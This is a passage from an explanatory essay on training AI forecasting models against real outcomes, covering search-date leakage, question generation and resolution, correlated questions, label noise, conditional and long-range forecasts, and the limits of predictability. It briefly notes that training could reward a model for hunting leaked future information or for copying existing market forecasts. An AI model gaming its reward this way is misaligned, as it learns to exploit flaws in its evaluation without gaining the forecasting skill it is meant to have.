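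After training, the model made fewer searches per question, down from 3.8 to 2.25. The paper interprets this as discipline, since the model stopped repeating searches that returned nothing. The model may also have learnt that this search tool wasn't very useful. In one published example, dated 11 June 2026, it had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, so it relied on an article from August 2024 and reasoned as if that year's election hadn't happened yet. It forecast 20% and got a good score because no such meeting took place. If this had happened in training, the reward could have reinforced relying on information that was nearly two years out of date.

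Ye and colleagues had more success with a dated archive of news, but only a small part of their gain came from the trained agent's choice of articles. Letting the model keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next made its forecasts slightly worse. They suspect this happened because they rewarded each forecast separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

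### How later information gets through

A search engine's date filter doesn't reliably keep out later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to fetch about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer.

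Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other articles were unchanged, but the websites had added links to newer stories beside them. One article from 2016 appeared next to a headline about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer to the forecasting question. Some pages also had the wrong date. One was supposedly last updated in 2020 but included Finland's entry into NATO in 2023.

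A model can also infer the answer from what a page leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could conclude that there hadn't been one.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions where the answer had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that gave away the answer or strongly hinted at it, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages. The clean pages, which averaged more than 70 per question, hardly helped. They may have been too old, since the cutoff was the day each question opened, or the model may have been poor at picking out what mattered.

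Developers have tried several stricter filters. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) puts a date limit in the search query, then drops any page whose publication date is missing, unreadable or too late. This won't catch a page that gives the wrong date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) checks both the search results and the full pages. Wang and colleagues report that its filter has access to the answer to the question. They say it once blocked a legitimate prediction of an award nomination because the prediction matched the outcome, though it was published two days before the announcement. If a filter removes correct predictions more often than wrong ones, a model trained with it could learn to give good sources too little weight.

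Wang and colleagues use a language model to check web pages for information from after the forecast date. This model sees neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, including any whose timing it couldn't establish. The researchers also search an archive of news pages that a crawler saved before the forecast date, so those pages can't contain later information. With these precautions, the forecasting model sees less than a person could have seen on that day.

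Even a low leak rate can matter when a model reads many search results. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found later facts in 1.37% of them. If leaks are independent, a model has a 24% chance of seeing at least one in 20 results and a 50% chance in 50 results. Many of these facts won't reveal the answer, but training rewards a model for finding the ones that do. The model might then learn to look for leaks, which won't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

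### Levy's runs with DeepSeek

In an early attempt, Levy combined outcome training with old versions of Wikipedia articles, but every model ended up forecasting 50%. He later built what he calls a cached internet, which includes Wikipedia, news search, archived web pages and dated data services. He used it to train DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger open-weight model, on real outcomes, this time without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

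Levy tested successive versions of the model on 100 questions chosen at random from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots. A typical question was whether any model would score at least 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark before May. Levy reports that the trained model clearly beat large commercial models in the same environment and that its results were still improving. DeepSeek had released the base model before the first test question opened, and all but a few of the training questions had resolved by then, which limits the ways the test answers could have leaked.

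A test of 100 questions can establish only large differences in accuracy. Suppose two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, on independent events with a 30% chance of happening. The margin of error on the difference between their Brier scores is then about 0.03. A lead of 0.05 would be convincing, but a lead of 0.025, as large as the superforecasters' lead over the public in 2024, could be luck. Levy also tested many versions of the model on the same 100 questions, so the best version's score is probably partly due to luck.

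Levy added tools and changed the training questions as he went, and he plotted the results against his spending, so the upward trend doesn't show what would happen in one long training run. He says the curve gets steeper partly because he found cheaper ways to train. For example, allowing as few as three tool calls per question in training and ten in the test worked well. The runs also used a different base model, labels and training method from the experiments in his thesis, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from search. Levy could measure that by training DeepSeek V3.1 twice on the same questions, once with the cached internet and once with fixed summaries.

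Leakage is less of a concern with the live results. In March 2026, Levy entered one version of the model in Metaculus competitions, where it won a few hundred dollars. He found that the trained model forecast better with ordinary live search than with the cached tools it had trained on. This is good evidence that the cached tools were limiting its accuracy, since the model was the same in both cases.

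Levy says his model still didn't beat the best existing systems. He attributes their lead to more elaborate information gathering and to combining forecasts from several models, and thinks some may also use simpler forms of reinforcement learning. His model may therefore trail partly because of the information it gets. This would be easy to check by giving his model the research that one of those systems collected.

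### Private data and faster reading

*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, credits the success of AI forecasters to large amounts of data from public and private sources. In the article, a co-founder of Preseen predicts that ordinary traders without expensive AI tools will soon be unable to profit on prediction markets.

Whether paid data improves accuracy depends on how often it changes the forecast. Suppose a shipping database is irrelevant to 19 questions out of 20 but moves the best forecast by 40 points on the other one. It would improve the average Brier score by 0.05 × 0.4², or 0.008, which is small but could decide a close contest. On questions about shipping alone, the improvement would be 0.16. General tournaments will therefore tend to understate the value of specialised data.

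AI systems can also read far more public information than a person has time for. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast from the company FutureSearch that cited 212 sources and took five minutes and $8. It put the probability at 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was read. We can't tell from one unresolved question who is right, but the forecast that cited 212 sources was close to the human's.

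AI systems probably have a larger advantage over people when the answer depends on obscure documents. Telling the Future (2026) mentions that Preseen's system followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. But people have some advantages too. AI systems can't always read web pages that depend on JavaScript, and none of the training systems described here can telephone a source.

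### Superhuman judgement or superhuman research?

The human forecaster who writes Telling the Future thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that this matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do the analysis and look up how often similar events happened instead of guessing.

Even with search, Wang and colleagues' agents did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. Some believed unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. Agents also found correct evidence and applied it to the wrong case. These mistakes came from weak judgement, and more information wouldn't necessarily have prevented them.

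To separate research from judgement, researchers could repeat Ye and colleagues' article swap with human forecasters. Superforecasters and an AI system would each forecast some questions from their own research and others from the other's research. If the superforecasters matched the AI system when they had its research, its advantage would lie in finding information. The superforecasters might need a briefing, since no one could read hundreds of articles per question, but the briefing would contain some of the system's judgement about what matters.

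A model passes the human ceiling as defined here if it becomes more accurate than the best human forecasters, whether it does so by reading more or by having better judgement. But a research advantage is easier for people to share. Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information, so a model could beat superforecasters who work without AI and only tie with those who have the same search tools. Better judgement would give the model an advantage even over forecasters who had read the same things.

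## Are there enough good questions, and does skill learnt on them carry over?

Software can now write thousands of forecasting questions a day, so training no longer depends on how many questions people can write. But there are still too few questions that are independent of one another and that run for longer than a few months. Skill learnt on short-term questions carries over to questions by other writers. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, though, and nobody knows how well they forecast decades ahead.

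### The window of usable questions

A training question has to resolve after the base model's knowledge cutoff, or the model may remember the answer. Lee and colleagues point out that a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to search or reason, so the reward improves neither skill. The question also has to resolve before the training update, because the reward depends on the outcome.

Suppose a model's knowledge ends in December 2025 and training starts at the end of June 2026. The training questions have to start and resolve within those six months. A one-week question can start at almost any point in that window, but a three-month question has to start in the first half, and a one-year question can't resolve in time.

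The researchers also lose questions when they switch to a newer base model. If its knowledge ends in March 2026, they can no longer use any question that resolved before then. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* warns that any fixed dataset loses value in this way. Its own questions stop in April 2025, so training text from later that year may contain all the answers.

An older base model has a longer window, but Lee and colleagues note that it's also less capable and knows less about recent events. Waiting also lengthens the window, but a better base model may be available by the time the extra questions have resolved.

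Questions that resolve very quickly are plentiful. *FutureWorld* collects about 2,047 a day, or roughly 750,000 a year, but they are all due to resolve the next day, so they don't ease the shortage of questions that take longer to resolve.

### A hundred questions about one election

Suppose candidates who lead the polls by a certain margin win 60% of the time, but a model thinks they win 80% of the time. The model trains on 100 questions, each about such a candidate in a separate election. About 60 of the candidates will win, and luck will rarely push that number above 70, so the outcomes will clearly show that 80% is too high.

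Now suppose all 100 questions concern the same national election. They ask who will win, who will become finance minister and whether a treaty will survive, and nearly all the answers depend on the winner. The poll leader has a 60% chance of winning. If the leader wins, the outcomes push the model's forecasts for poll leaders even higher, and if the leader loses, they push those forecasts down. In both cases, the 100 questions show the model little more than whether one poll leader won.

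Statisticians have a formula for this. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions give about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine, and another 900 questions about the same election would raise that only to ten. The extra questions can still teach the model how parts of an election fit together, for example that a party that wins one region usually wins its neighbour. They can't teach it how often poll leaders win.

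Questions can look different and still depend on the same events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that the researchers' software wrote, including 84 about hurricanes and other extreme weather. Three of these are about whether the 2025 Atlantic season would have at least 15 named storms, at least four major hurricanes, and a total storm energy above a certain level. A busy hurricane season would make "yes" more likely on all three. Yet when the researchers had a language model compare pairs of questions on the same topic, it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and found no duplicates.

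*FutureWorld* groups similar questions within each subject and keeps one from each group, which reduces a day's supply to 500. This removes near-copies, but the remaining questions can still share a cause, such as a heatwave that affects both the temperature in Dallas and the price of electricity in Texas.

Correlated questions also make test results look more certain than they are. Ye and colleagues tested their model with 797 forecasts about 230 events. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole events, so several forecasts about one event didn't count as independent evidence.

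A short window causes a similar problem because everything in it happens under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on economic indicators during a boom and then has to forecast in a recession. They suggest sampling questions that are only weakly correlated, but no sample will include a recession if the window doesn't contain one.

### Writing questions automatically

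Bosse and colleagues work at the forecasting company FutureSearch. Their software produces questions in six steps:

1. **Collect.** It gathered 2,500 texts as starting points, mostly news articles. Without them, language models tend to suggest vague or repetitive topics.
2. **Draft.** A language model with web search wrote up to seven rough questions about each text, 14,073 in total. In earlier experiments without search, models wrote questions that events had already overtaken, such as whether a space mission would happen in 2025 after it had moved to 2026.
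3. **Sharpen.** Another agent added precise conditions for a "yes".
4. **Filter.** Separate agents rated each question's quality, clarity and whether software would be able to find the answer. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed. After the removal of duplicates, about one draft in nine remained.
5. **Resolve.** After the deadlines, three Gemini 3 Pro agents looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent acted as tiebreaker.
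6. **Check.** A human forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand.

The human found four mistakes. Two answers were the wrong way round, and two questions should have had no answer because the source they relied on hadn't published the data. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the software resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, and say this is better than the rate of about 8% on Metaculus. But their interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as Metaculus's. Outside experts who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

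The human took an average of 13 minutes to check each question. At that rate, checking 50,000 training questions would take nearly 11,000 hours, so most answers in a large training set will never get a careful human check.

This method still has to wait for events to happen. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* avoids the wait by writing questions from articles that already contain the answers. It drafted about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. The researchers then kept at most one question per article and removed leaked answers, numerical answers and older events, which left 7% of the drafts. When they gave another model the source article with each question, it answered 95% correctly. The other 5% could be bad questions or mistakes by that model.

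Questions written this way can only cover events that newspapers reported. Their supply also depends on which publishers allow access, and Reuters and the Associated Press now block the public web crawl that the researchers used.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues avoid the wait without basing questions on their answers. They pick a past date and generate questions about what might happen next, using only news articles published before that date. A separate model then resolves the questions using later news. This needs no human labelling, so researchers can produce more questions by choosing more dates and articles. But the events still have to fall inside the base model's window, and the training questions cover only seven months of forecast dates.

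Turtel and colleagues discard the questions that this second model can't resolve confidently. This could make events look more common than they are, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. Suppose the correct answer to 30% of the questions is "yes", and the model confidently resolves 95% of those but only 80% of the others. About 34% of the remaining questions will have the answer "yes", so a model trained on them will learn to forecast probabilities about four points too high.

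### How wrong answers shift the forecast

Let a be the share of true "yes" answers that the resolver records as "no", and b the share of true "no" answers that it records as "yes". If these mistakes are random, a model trained on the recorded answers will learn to forecast

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

instead of the true probability q. For example:

| True probability | 2% of all answers flipped | 5% of all answers flipped | 10% of "yes" answers missed |
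| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 23% | 18% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 59% | 54% |
| 95% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 85.5% |

Random flips in both directions pull every forecast towards 50%. They hardly change forecasts that are already close to 50%, but can triple the forecast for a rare event. That error adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score, so it might not show up on a leaderboard, but it would matter a great deal to someone insuring against the event.

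The last column describes a resolver that treats a lack of news as a "no". This is reasonable for a question about an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported. It's less reliable for another of Bosse and colleagues' questions, whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that one wrong because finding no reports didn't mean it hadn't happened.

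Asking several agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. All three also shared a bias against annulling questions, and only the Claude agent ever annulled one.

### What makes a good training question

Two careful readers would interpret a good training question the same way. Its answer is uncertain on the forecast date, but a forecaster can find evidence about it. Strong forecasters should also score better than weak ones over many such questions.

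A fair die fails the last condition because nobody can forecast a roll better than anyone else. Bosse and colleagues say that asking whether Apple's share price will be above some level on a given day fails it too, since forecasters can't be expected to beat an efficient market consistently.

Some questions are useful only early in training. The researchers found that the answer is almost always "no" to questions about whether a large institution will carry out a plan within three months of announcing it. Once a model has learnt this, more such questions teach it very little, because its rollouts all give much the same low probability.

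Mantic says in its post for Thinking Machines that it avoided testing on the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament because scores there separated strong and weak forecasters less clearly. It also says that stronger models will need harder questions.

Bosse and colleagues' questions still distinguish between fairly strong models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134. Breaking each of 500 questions into smaller ones and researching those too seemed to help Gemini 3 Pro, whose score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, though the gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

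Researchers have to apply this test to whole sets of questions. Suppose a strong model forecasts 80%, a weak one forecasts 60%, and the true probability is 80%. The strong model scores better only if the event happens. If researchers kept only the questions on which the strong model scored better, every remaining event would have happened, and training would push forecasts towards 100%. Before anyone knows the answers, they could instead choose questions on which the two models disagree.

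One of Lee and colleagues' suggestions carries a similar risk. They would choose the forecast date for an old event by finding a time when a model's forecast had become more accurate but was still uncertain. Accuracy is measured against the outcome, so this method would favour dates when the latest news pointed towards what happened. A model trained on such dates could learn to trust the latest news too much.

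People can write training questions for a model that forecasts better than they do, because the outcome of each event provides the answer. They only need to find uncertain events for which some evidence exists beforehand. The supply of hard questions therefore needn't run out when the model reaches human level, although it may be difficult to recognise which uncertain events a better forecaster could predict.

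Researchers disagree about how strictly to filter questions. Lee and colleagues favour quantity, partly because Turtel and colleagues got better results than Halawi and colleagues without using the latter's quality filters. But those two experiments also used different training methods. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compares the approaches more directly, and found that 10,000 fully filtered questions produced a better model than 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. The smaller set came entirely from Forbes, so the choice of news source may explain some of the difference. Quantity also helped, as Llama 3.1 8B kept improving when trained on larger and larger parts of the filtered set.

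### Using events the model could remember

Far more events happened before a model's knowledge cutoff than after it. Lee and colleagues propose two ways to use them.

Lee and colleagues' first suggestion is to ask about things the model remembers poorly, such as how two facts compare. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who asked models which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Models not trained on this task were right about half the time, even when they knew the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs from before the cutoff, a model chose correctly on 77% of 1,500 later pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest similar comparisons between products launched at the same time. They say it's still unknown whether this kind of practice improves forecasting in general.

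They also propose changing the outcome so that remembering it doesn't help. For a SpaceX launch that succeeded in March 2024, researchers would choose an earlier date when success was still uncertain, then give the model real articles up to that date, followed by invented ones that lead to a failure. The model would then have to read the articles to forecast well.

Lee and colleagues would keep the invented events realistic by using the model's own forecast on the earlier date to guide how often they include such events. This could teach the model to pay attention to evidence, but the invented outcomes could also repeat the model's mistakes.

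### New formats and little-discussed topics

In *Future-as-Label*, the gains from training on generated questions carried over to human-written ones. Skill can also carry over between question formats. The *FutureWorld* models trained only on yes-or-no questions but improved on a daily test that included multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found less transfer in the other direction. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers trained their final model on both. The model became better calibrated on general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. Those tests aren't about current events, so it had probably learnt to state its confidence more accurately in general.

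Levy reports that training on prices from heavily traded markets quickly improved forecasts on those markets but generalised poorly to other questions. He suspects that popular markets attract so much commentary that the model learns to look for someone else's forecast, which doesn't work on a question nobody has written about. Training on a wider mix of questions, including whether a person would regret a particular decision, seemed to generalise best to a later Metaculus tournament.

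His explanation is plausible, but he gives no figures for the comparison, and he changed several things between runs. The poor results could also come from using prices as labels. He could separate the two causes by training one model on popular questions and another on obscure ones, with real outcomes as labels for both, and testing each on both kinds.

Forecasts are most useful on questions that don't already have a good forecast to copy. If he is right, training on busy markets, chosen for their reliable prices, prepares a model least for those questions.

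Skill may also fail to carry over to fields that are changing unusually fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. A forecaster who starts from the past rate of similar events will do badly if the pace keeps increasing. But these failures are correlated, so they could be one large mistake about the speed of AI progress instead of many separate ones.

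### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts at the institute think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at this, but expect gradual improvement. They are preparing a new test, which should be more informative because the first one used earlier models.

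Outcome training can reward conditional forecasts correctly by scoring them only when the condition comes true. If the condition has probability c, the expected reward is c times what it would be on an ordinary question about the same outcome, so the honest forecast still maximizes it. But if each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, 1,000 questions will produce only about 200 scores, and a question conditional on a policy that no government adopts will never produce one.

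Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a decision-maker has in mind. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections, and voters usually blame the government:

| Economy before the election | Chance the opposition wins | Chance of a recession afterwards, whoever wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% |

Suppose a recession follows 50% of opposition victories and 20% of government victories, although the winner has no effect on the economy. Outcome training correctly rewards a model for forecasting 50% and 20%, but anyone who read the difference as the effect of voting for the opposition would be badly misled.

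The model could remove this error by forecasting separately for weak and strong economies. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could do this with many more variables than a person could. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of humans but manageable for software. At least one company is already trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if it leaves out an important cause.

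Real outcomes can't settle such questions directly, because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see the true effect. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, but it could show whether AI systems that are good at ordinary forecasts are noticeably worse at causal ones.

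### Forecasts decades ahead

A model could become better than the best humans at forecasting the next few months without becoming better at forecasting the next 30 years. Over a few months, it helps to read the latest news quickly and to know how rarely governments meet their deadlines. Over decades, today's news matters less, and slow changes in technology, population and institutions matter more.

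Small errors can also grow large over time. Suppose a certain kind of war has a 2% chance of starting each year, and a model thinks the chance is 3%. Its forecast for the next three months will be only a quarter of a percentage point too high, but its forecast for the next 30 years will be 60% when the true probability is 45%. If the yearly chance never changed, short-term questions could in principle reveal the error, but it would take about 12,000 independent ones. But the yearly chance may well change over 30 years, and then short-term questions can't show how it will change.

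There aren't enough outcomes to train models on much longer-range questions. Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts up to ten years ahead, so some of their questions from 2024 won't resolve until 2034. In Ye and colleagues' work, training on extra forecast dates improved the Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 2) by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days before the outcome. More training on early forecasts may therefore be especially valuable, but a benefit seen at a few weeks may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead.

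Before outcomes are known, researchers can at least check whether long-range forecasts contradict one another. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2027 than by 2028, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used such checks on questions about events up to 2028. Training improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%. This is encouraging because consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, although a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would also pass both of the checks described above.

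Human performance over such periods is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one promising study, of human forecasts 25 years ahead. The ideal test would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them, which researchers could try by training a model only on text from before 1990, for example. That model would have much less to learn from than today's models. Its forecasts would also all concern the same few decades, so even hundreds of questions might provide only a few independent results.

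## How much more accurate than the best humans could any forecaster be?

Nobody has measured how much of the best forecasters' remaining error is avoidable, and the published estimates of the possible improvement rest on loose analogies. The superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.096 in ForecastBench's 2024 study, and perfect foresight would score 0. If most of that 0.096 is irreducible uncertainty, even perfectly trained models will level off just above human level. Studies of sport, films and social media suggest that extra data and more sophisticated methods often add little accuracy, but they don't show that forecasters of world events have reached the limit.

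### Why the limit isn't a property of the event alone

Irreducible uncertainty depends on when a forecaster answers and what they can know by then. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting the chance that two flips of a fair coin both land heads. Before the first flip, the best forecast is 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.19. After the first flip, the best forecast is 0% or 50%, and the expected score is 0.125. After the second flip, the expected score is 0. Political events also become more predictable as they approach, but nobody can calculate how much irreducible uncertainty remains.

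*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) splits expected squared error into irreducible error and learning error. For yes-or-no questions, these are the averages over all cases of q(1 − q) and (p − q)², the two terms from the proof that the Brier score is proper. More training cases reduce only learning error. More facts about each case reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the forecaster has to learn what each extra fact means.

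They also interviewed 40 families to find out why algorithms had failed to predict children's school grades. The algorithms had survey data up to age nine and had to predict grades at 15. The interviews suggested several reasons:

- Bella's father died after she turned nine, and she began to struggle at school. No survey at age nine could have recorded this.
- Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. A survey could have asked about this but didn't.
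- Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it didn't convey how badly they fought.

All three add to the irreducible error of an algorithm that has only the survey. A better survey could have helped with Lola and Hennessey, and a forecast at a later age could have helped with Bella.

### The case for little room

Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, thinks human forecasters may already be close to the limit, in which case AI systems will level off at or slightly above the best humans. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes this argument and replies to it. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post quotes a similar prediction from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially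 humans working in teams with simple software.

Reeves relies on a study he co-wrote, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010). It compares betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models on over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The football and baseball models use only how often home teams win and how many recent games each team has won. The film model uses how many screens will show the film and how many people have searched for it online.

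The errors below are root mean squared errors. For a yes-or-no forecast, this is the square root of the Brier score.

| What the forecast predicts | Same forecast every time | Simple model | Market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football, points between the teams | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, whether the home team wins | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

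The market's error was 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. For baseball, the two errors were about equal. In a contest where football fans gave probabilities, the error was within 1% of the football market's.

The size of these gaps depends on the baseline used for comparison. In football, the simple model removes 11% of the squared error of a constant forecast, and the market removes 16%. The market's reduction is therefore about one and a half times the model's, although its error was only 3% smaller. For films, the simple model removes 87% and the market 88%. Film revenue is quite predictable, but the traders' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a simple model based on two easily obtained numbers.

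Leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which might make sport unusually hard to predict, so Goel and colleagues repeated the football test on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record met one with a losing record. The constant forecast did worse, with an error of 15.1 points, but the simple model's error was 13.5, close to the two markets' errors of 13.0 and 13.2. They also cite research in which corrected polls and a model based on voters' views of the most important issue each predicted election winners better than a prediction market did.

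These results are good evidence that forecasting often has steep diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence of a limit, because a market and a simple model can score about the same while both miss something important. Goel and colleagues did run one check that bears on the limit. They added the teams' identities to the Las Vegas market's prediction, and the error stayed at 13.3 points, so the prediction already reflected whatever that information could contribute. A forecaster with information from team doctors might still have done better.

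### What happens with a huge amount of data

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for a limit to prediction in a field with far more data than geopolitics. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would share a post containing a link, using only information from before the post appeared. They had 852 million posts from February 2015, and they trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

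The study measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. Facts about the content alone explained less than 5% of the variation. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised this to almost 20%. The best model also used data on how widely people had shared the user's previous posts, and it explained 48%. A model that used only this measure of past success did almost as well.

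Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining variation is probably chance. But a very well-calibrated model in an earlier Twitter study explained only about 34% of the variation. Their model did better with more data and better measures, although the two studies used different posts. So a well-calibrated forecaster with large errors may still have room to improve.

Because nobody can calculate the true limit for Twitter, Martin and colleagues also built a simulated network of 7 million users. Each simulated post spread from one user to the next with a fixed probability. They ran 8 billion simulations, with 1,000 runs for every combination of starting user and infectiousness. Identical runs differed only by chance, so they could calculate exactly how well a perfect forecaster would do.

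If all posts were equally infectious, a perfect forecaster could explain 93% of the variation in how widely they spread. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the limit fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew how infectious each post was. This is probably because more infectious posts sometimes spread enormously and sometimes don't. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also greatly reduced accuracy. In one setting, increasing the error in estimated infectiousness from 20% to 30% reduced the explained variation from 80% to below 60%.

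This shows that a forecaster can know everything about the starting conditions and still be wrong much of the time. The exact percentages depend on a simplified model of how posts spread. Martin and colleagues also excluded forecasts that use a post's early popularity, which they say are much more accurate. People who forecast wars and elections can usually update as events unfold, so the highest accuracy they could reach rises over the life of a question.

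The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions over a much longer period. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) had 160 teams predict six outcomes using data from a long-running study of American families. For school grades, Lundberg and colleagues report that the teams had 12,942 facts about each child and 2,121 children to train on. The best model explained 19% of the variation in grades. Across the six outcomes, the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark.

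The data had six times as many facts as children, so learning error was probably large too. Lundberg and colleagues think both kinds of error contributed, and we can't tell from the challenge how much each did. The challenge also used a single survey, with a gap of six years between the data and the outcomes, whereas a forecaster on Metaculus can look for new evidence until the question closes.

### Alexander's reply

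Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He points out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams as equal as possible, because nobody would watch a game with an obvious winner. Governments don't balance wars and elections this way, so some questions about them, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, are easier than any question about a football game.

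He supports this with Brier scores. Football markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat it by 0.13, so the professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football markets.

This comparison is misleading because forecasters can beat a constant forecast of 50% just by knowing that most things don't change. In the tournaments that Satopää and colleagues studied, about 20% of questions ended in a change from the status quo. A forecaster who always put the chance of change at 20% would score 0.16, which is 0.09 better than one who always said 50%. If Metaculus questions are similar, most of the 0.13 difference requires no knowledge of particular events.

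Alexander's argument gets better support from comparing each group with a constant forecast of the event's usual frequency. In football, the constant forecast scores 0.24 and the markets score 0.21, so the markets remove about an eighth of the error. In the tournaments, individual superforecasters scored 0.08 a month before resolution, half the constant forecast's 0.16. Such percentages are hard to compare when one kind of event is much rarer than the other, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out about the Fragile Families results. But a difference this large suggests that world events are more predictable than football. It doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.08 anyone could remove.

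Alexander also suggests that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster may face almost no irreducible uncertainty on some questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He thinks a genius who understood both AI and economics might know nearly everything relevant. This seems too optimistic for a question with more than 20 years to run. Wars and new laws could affect the answer, and many of the events that will cause them haven't happened yet.

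### Three estimates of the maximum

Alexander then estimates the highest score that any AI could reach. He uses an approximate scale based on Metaculus scores, where GPT-4 and the average human score 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. Each estimate assumes that AI's final lead over the best humans will be as large as some other lead:

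| Comparison | Estimated maximum | Average forecast for events that happen, if the market says 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markets over simple models in 2010 | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

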